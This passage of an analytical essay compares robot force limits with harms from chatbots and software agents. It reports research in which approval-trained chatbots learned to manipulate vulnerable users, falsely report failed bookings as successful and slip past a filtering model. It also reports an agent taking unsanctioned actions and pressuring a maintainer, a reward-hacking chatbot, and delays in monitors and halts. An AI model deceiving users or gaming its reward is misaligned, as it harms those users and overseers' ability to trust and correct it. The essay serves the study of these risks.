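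In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposes requiring developers to document why a training run is safe before continuing it. This resembles the risk assessment that an integrator completes before a robot goes into service. OpenAI admits it can't yet make such arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

If a model works offline before it uses the internet, it has to practise on copies of the internet. The gap between simulation and reality that affected Mulkana and colleagues' robot arm will therefore appear when the model first goes online.

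OpenAI has also built a stop. After an order to halt, a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds. Thumm and Althoff's simulated arm needed at least 0.2 seconds to stop from full speed, and the same reasoning that gives a robot's separation distance shows what a delay means for software. An agent that takes $f$ actions per second takes

$$n=f\,(T_d+T_h)$$

actions between going wrong and stopping, where $T_d$ is the time until someone or something notices and $T_h$ is the time the halt takes. At two actions per second, a 35-second halt allows 70 more. In AISI's case noticing took much longer than stopping. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, the alert came on 28 July, and AISI had ended every run within an hour of it. A 35-second halt would have shortened those three days by about an hour, while a monitor that caught the first action could have prevented nearly all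 of the rest.

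## Where does the comparison with physical contact break down?

Force is convenient to limit because an installer can measure it, it usually hurts before it injures, and the person feels it at once. Many harms from chatbots and software agents lack some of these properties, so a method from robotics can fail against them even when engineers apply it correctly. The comparison also needs a definition of "harm" that covers a bruise, a false belief and a deleted file.

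### Harm compared with what?

On the most widely accepted definition, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account, because it compares what happened with something that didn't. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned it into a number. In simplified form, the expected harm of an action is

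$$h=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\ U_{\text{default}}-U_{\text{actual}}\}\big].$$

$U$ is how well off the person is, and the default is the action used for comparison, such as giving a patient no treatment. Taking the maximum with zero keeps one person's gain from cancelling another's loss.

Their example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. One drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A second drug cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but the first kills nobody. Half of the people the second drug kills would have recovered without it, so if survival counts as 1 and death as 0, its expected harm is 0.1.

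Richens and colleagues also prove that the average effect of an action equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Both drugs raise survival by 30 percentage points, but the second has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. This matters for chatbot trials, which mostly compare averages. Kirk and colleagues found that friendlier chatbots had no average effect on emotional health. That could mean that nobody was affected, or that some people got worse while others improved by as much. Telling these apart requires a causal model of how each person would have fared otherwise, whereas it is obvious how a resting hand would have fared without a blow.

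A well-known objection concerns harms that would have happened anyway. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses an example in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits him. The cannonball would have killed him, so the simple comparison absurdly implies that the heart attack did no harm. A developer could excuse a chatbot in the same way by arguing that another chatbot would have confirmed the user's delusion an hour later.

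Beckers and colleagues avoid this with a stricter definition of cause. They consider what would have happened without the heart attack while holding fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him. They also require the outcome to be worse than a default level of well-being, but they give no general method for choosing that level and accept that reasonable people will disagree about it. Richens and colleagues instead trace separate causal paths. Under both approaches, someone has to choose what counts as normal before anyone can calculate the harm.

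### A dose that caps the harm

Fifty newtons from a blunt surface may hurt one person's hand and not another's, but it won't break either hand. Limiting force therefore roughly limits harm. Limiting the amount of information in a message doesn't, because the same home address can be harmless when a chatbot gives it to a courier and dangerous when it gives it to a violent former partner.

Counting manipulative replies doesn't work well either. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites a study of 10,101 people in which a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) found something similar with 233 participants in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Each participant discussed made-up decisions with a neutral assistant, one with a hidden aim, or one with a hidden aim and established psychological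 tactics. In emotional decisions, such as how to handle a conflict, people moved to a harmful option in 13% of cases with the neutral assistant and in about 42% with either of the others. The added tactics did not change how often people moved to a harmful option.

Kirk's team set friendliness to exact levels, but attachment peaked at a middle level, so capping friendliness above that level wouldn't limit the harm.

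Software agents are easier to limit. An agent that can spend at most $50 without approval can't lose more than that through unapproved purchases, and one that can't open the customer database can't leak it. These limits work because they restrict what the agent can reach. The same approach protects some privacy in chatbots, which can't disclose an address they never had. The comparison with force fails completely for deception, because a chatbot needs only words to deceive someone, and restricting what it can reach doesn't prevent that.

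### Harm without a warning

A volunteer under the plunger knew when to stop the test, but most of the people Sabour's team exposed to manipulation didn't notice it. In the emotional scenarios, 87% of participants with the neutral assistant called it helpful, compared with 86% for the manipulative assistant and 76% for the one that also used psychological tactics. Fewer than one in ten in either manipulation group mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. Suspicion was more common in financial decisions, reaching 29% with the assistant that used psychological tactics. Participants had nothing real to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual, but the gap between their ratings and their choices is still large.

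Some harms in conversations with Claude produce regret, but too late to prevent them. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which people sent messages that the chatbot had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives. Many regretted it immediately. In another group of about 50, people had adopted false beliefs, for example that intelligence agencies were watching them. Some had lost money or ended relationships, but most still held the belief. This is partly a matter of logic, since anyone who recognises a belief as false no longer holds it. Waiting for the person to complain is therefore a poor way to detect this harm.

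Dependence may give more warning, because researchers could watch for possible signs of it before anyone reaches a crisis. At the end of the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot. The roughly 44% who did also reported more sadness when conversations ended, 66 points out of 100 compared with 36 among the others. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month of use as after a single conversation, though the team didn't randomly assign people between these two studies. Politeness probably explains some of the goodbyes.

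Pain can also fail to warn of harm. When nerve damage has dulled it, another person has to watch for the harm, and someone could watch for false beliefs in the same way. Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for distorted beliefs grew during most of the conversations in which it was already moderate or severe, while users rarely tested what they believed. A monitor might detect that growth, but it would need access to private conversations, whereas a force sensor collects very little information about the worker it protects.

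### Delay and people outside the exchange

A blow hurts within a fraction of a second, so an experimenter can tell which force caused the pain. But some effects of chatbots appear only with repeated use. After four weeks, people who used friendlier versions of Kirk's chatbot were about 5 points out of 100 more inclined to believe that AI is really conscious. It is debatable whether that belief is harmful, but a single conversation had no significant effect, so a test limited to one session would have missed the change.

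Effects can also outlast the conversation. In *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), a study of 120 people, manipulative messages that appealed to authority had the strongest effect, and people took longest to recover from them. The study also suggests that effects may spread from one user to another. Sharma and colleagues argue that small distortions can compound, because someone who acts on a false belief ends up in circumstances shaped by it.

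Limits can be set even when harm is delayed. Noise damages hearing over years, yet employers limit workers' daily exposure to it. These limits are possible because researchers followed exposed workers for a long time and learned how daily doses relate to later hearing loss. Researchers could in principle study chatbot users the same way, but companies change their models every few months, so the exposure would not stay constant for long.

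Harm to outsiders is a more serious problem for the method used in Mainz and Magdeburg, which relied on volunteers who could stop the test. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 50% more often than people did. Even brief conversations with a sycophantic model made users less willing to repair a quarrel. Part of that harm falls on the friend they quarreled with, who never talked to the chatbot and can't stop the conversation.

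The number of outsiders can be large. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences. In their simulated elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On simulated social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to remain truthful. Real audiences may react differently, but if they react the same way, the harm would reach people who never read the posts but live under the government that other voters chose.

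A robot can hit a passer-by, but only one within its reach, and the force limits apply to that person too. By contrast, an agent in the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 tests pressured a maintainer who was nowhere near the test. A developer can't measure such people's thresholds beforehand, because nobody knows who they will be.

### Predicting distress from words

The two-mass model gives a speed limit for any robot arm, but no comparable law connects words with distress. "You were right to leave" may comfort one reader and push another into a bad decision, depending on their circumstances, which the chatbot may know little about.

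Statistical prediction can still work well. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model at Meta to predict whether a user would give a reply a heart emoji. They used it to score replies from ten versions of Meta's chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that users then gave. A developer could therefore tell fairly reliably, before release, which version people would like more.

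This prediction is about averages, and hearts measure liking rather than harm. The team found that slower signals, such as whether people keep using the chatbot, can be much harder to predict. Predicting distress in the same way would require about a million examples labelled with what later happened to the user, and no company seems to have published such a dataset.

The contact model has errors too, as the tests on commercial robots showed, but an installer can find them in an afternoon by having the robot hit a measuring instrument. Training a robot against the model also doesn't change the mechanics of contact. Hearts, by contrast, became a worse guide to quality when Meta's team trained a chatbot to earn them, which it had not done with the ten versions in its comparison.

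### When stopping does harm

A robot arm's usual fallback is to stop moving. A chatbot's nearest equivalent is to refuse or say nothing, which may leave someone in a crisis without help. Becoming cold and formal isn't necessarily safe either. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest version of Kirk's chatbot, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

User feedback doesn't show which refusals are harmful. Han and colleagues found that their heart predictor sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, because people rarely reward a chatbot for refusing. They tried to filter these cases out of the training data, with little success, so they relied on a separate safety score.

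A self-driving car has a similar problem at highway speed. Beckers and colleagues describe a car that will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds. Its manufacturer assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so instead of alerting its driver, Bob, the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. If the default is that Bob is unhurt, the car harmed him. But doing nothing would have injured him more, so the car didn't harm him in their stricter sense. Bob replies that he could have steered around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he's right and the alert counts as an available action, the car did harm him in the stricter sense.

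How we judge a refusal likewise depends on what else the chatbot could have done. If its only options were to refuse or give dangerous advice, refusing was the better choice. If it could have stayed in the conversation and suggested a crisis line, the refusal looks much worse.

Whether an action harms someone also depends on what they had reason to expect. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* defines harm so that withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States, where tips are a normal part of a waiter's income, but not in a country where nobody expects them. If an AI system refuses to write a poem for a stranger, the stranger at most misses a benefit. Suddenly withdrawing a companion app from someone who has used it every night for a year is closer to withholding a tip from an American waiter.

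Robots don't always have a safe stop either, for example when a finger is trapped or a humanoid may fall. A chatbot often has more alternatives than a robot, including passing the conversation to a person. So the difference is one of degree, and designers can reduce it by preparing a better fallback than silence. Databases already provide one for software agents by grouping changes into a transaction, which either completes as a whole or leaves everything as it was. An agent that stops halfway through a transaction therefore does no damage, although a sent email has no equivalent protection.

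### Training on approval

If a robot in the Mainz trial had earned a reward whenever the volunteer didn't press the stop button, it could have learned to press gently, or to pin down the hand that held the button. With the hand pinned, the volunteer would have felt just as much pain, but the record would have shown none. A robot's strategy can change what a person reports, but not how their tissue responds to a given force. Chatbot developers depend heavily on such reports.

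Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a language model trains on users' approval. They used simulated users, partly because an experiment with real people might have been unethical. Most of the training worked like this:

1. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with ordinary safety training, held conversations with simulated users.
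2. Another language model took the user's point of view and rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. The chatbot trained on these examples, and the cycle began again, until its ratings stopped rising.

The conversations started from about 128,000 different situations in four settings. At first, the researchers assumed that every user was "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win that user's approval.

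| Setting | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Encourage drinking, theft or violence when users wanted approval for it |
| Booking a ticket or table | Claim success after the booking system had failed, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view |

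In one therapy-like conversation, the trained chatbot praised a pharmacist's plan to take medication from work and sell it to pay for lottery tickets. Before training, the model had behaved well in nearly all of these situations, apart from some risky advice. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

Not everyone rewards bad advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with fewer gameable users. When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while it treated the other 98% properly. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Let $p$ be the probability, given what the chatbot knows about a user, that the user is gameable. If a harmful reply gains $G$ points with a gameable user and loses $L$ points with anyone else, it raises the expected score when

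$$pG>(1-p)L,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{L}{G+L}.$$

If the gain is 3 points and the loss is 6, the harmful reply gains points on average only when $p$ is above two thirds. Without any information about the user, $p$ is 0.02, so the harmful reply loses points on average. But the chatbot had notes about each user's character, and a note that someone was easily led could raise $p$ almost to 1. With these notes, the chatbot could harm a small minority while keeping everyone else satisfied.

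The chatbot could learn to target gameable users even when the notes contained nothing about character. In one version, half of the users were gameable, and the researchers made all the gameable users prefer red and all the others prefer blue. The chatbot learned to target people who liked red. In another version, the opening information was the same for every user, so the chatbot had to work out from the conversation which kind of user it had. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

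Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed in ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly in the therapy setting but improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting this stopped the false claims of success, but the chatbot learned to steer people away from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at the destination. The second model often missed this subtler behaviour, even though it had access to the failed bookings and explicit instructions to treat hidden errors as deception.

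These experiments show that such behaviour can develop, but not how common it is. The booking system failed every time. In the advice setting, simulated users who took the risk had a good experience, which the researchers concede is unrealistic. The harmful behaviour also appeared in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, though these are small and old by late-2026 standards.

### What happened with real users

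Meta's experiment with hearts provides some evidence from real people. Han and colleagues released three versions of the chatbot, trained with different weights on hearts, and each answered at least a million prompts. The version trained with the greatest weight on hearts earned 28% more of them. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of replies, up from 0.7%, and sometimes in every turn, because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Repeated goodbyes are more irritating than dangerous, but the gains in hearts were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where vulnerable people may be easiest to influence.

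Developers have since become more cautious. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes later work at Meta and concludes that predictors of user reactions are unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so the predictors learn to score flattery highly. The team now uses them only as additional scores when it ranks possible replies.

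The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 had a related cause. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Leaving out users' ratings doesn't solve the problem entirely. Sharma and colleagues tested a model trained to judge whether replies were helpful, honest and harmless, and it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply that was more likely to disempower the user. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several user behaviours over several periods of time instead of one reaction. This should make it easier for a developer to see which behaviour the chatbot is exploiting, and the developer could then give that behaviour less weight in the reward. However,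 a chatbot can influence all of these behaviours.

Roboticists would keep the learner from influencing the measuring instrument. A chatbot developer can do part of this by having outside researchers track users' friendships, sleep and mood, and by never training on the results. The separation would be incomplete, because a user misled by the chatbot may also give the researchers misleading answers. This influence over the measurement is the deepest difference from physical contact, and it is partly the developer's choice, since nothing forces a company to train on users' approval.

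### How firm are the robot limits?

The limits for robots are less objective than a figure in newtons suggests. They are based on volunteers' reports of pain, disputed pressure readings and a percentile that a committee chose. Chatbot researchers face similar problems when they use questionnaires, disputed scales and arbitrary cut-offs.

Both robots and software can cause some harms that are measurable and others that are not. A robot arm that frightens a worker causes a harm with no agreed unit, as a chatbot may. When an agent deletes files, though, an engineer can count the damage.

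The pain researchers had a way to settle their disagreements, which researchers who study dependence or deception mostly lack. If two laboratories get different pressures, they can exchange plungers and pressure films and test the same people. Researchers who define dependence differently would first have to agree on what they are measuring.

| Property | Robot contact | Chatbot | Software agent |
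|---|---|---|---|
| A dose that caps the harm | Yes, force and pressure for each body part | Not for deception; limited access protects some privacy | Partly, through caps on money, data and permissions |
| A warning before serious harm | Usually pain, but not in a numb hand | Sometimes for dependence, rarely for false beliefs | Often none before an irreversible command |
| Timing and victims | At once, to the person touched | Often after weeks, and sometimes to outsiders | Often at once, but people may notice late; often to outsiders |
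| Prediction from the design | Mechanics, with errors that an instrument can reveal | Statistics about average reactions | Good for simple commands, poor for effects on people |
| A safe way to stop | Usually, except when clamping or falling | Not always, since refusal can leave someone without help | Often, if changes are all-or-nothing |
| A measurement the learner can't influence | Yes, with a separate force sensor | No, if it trains on users' approval | Only if someone checks the result independently |
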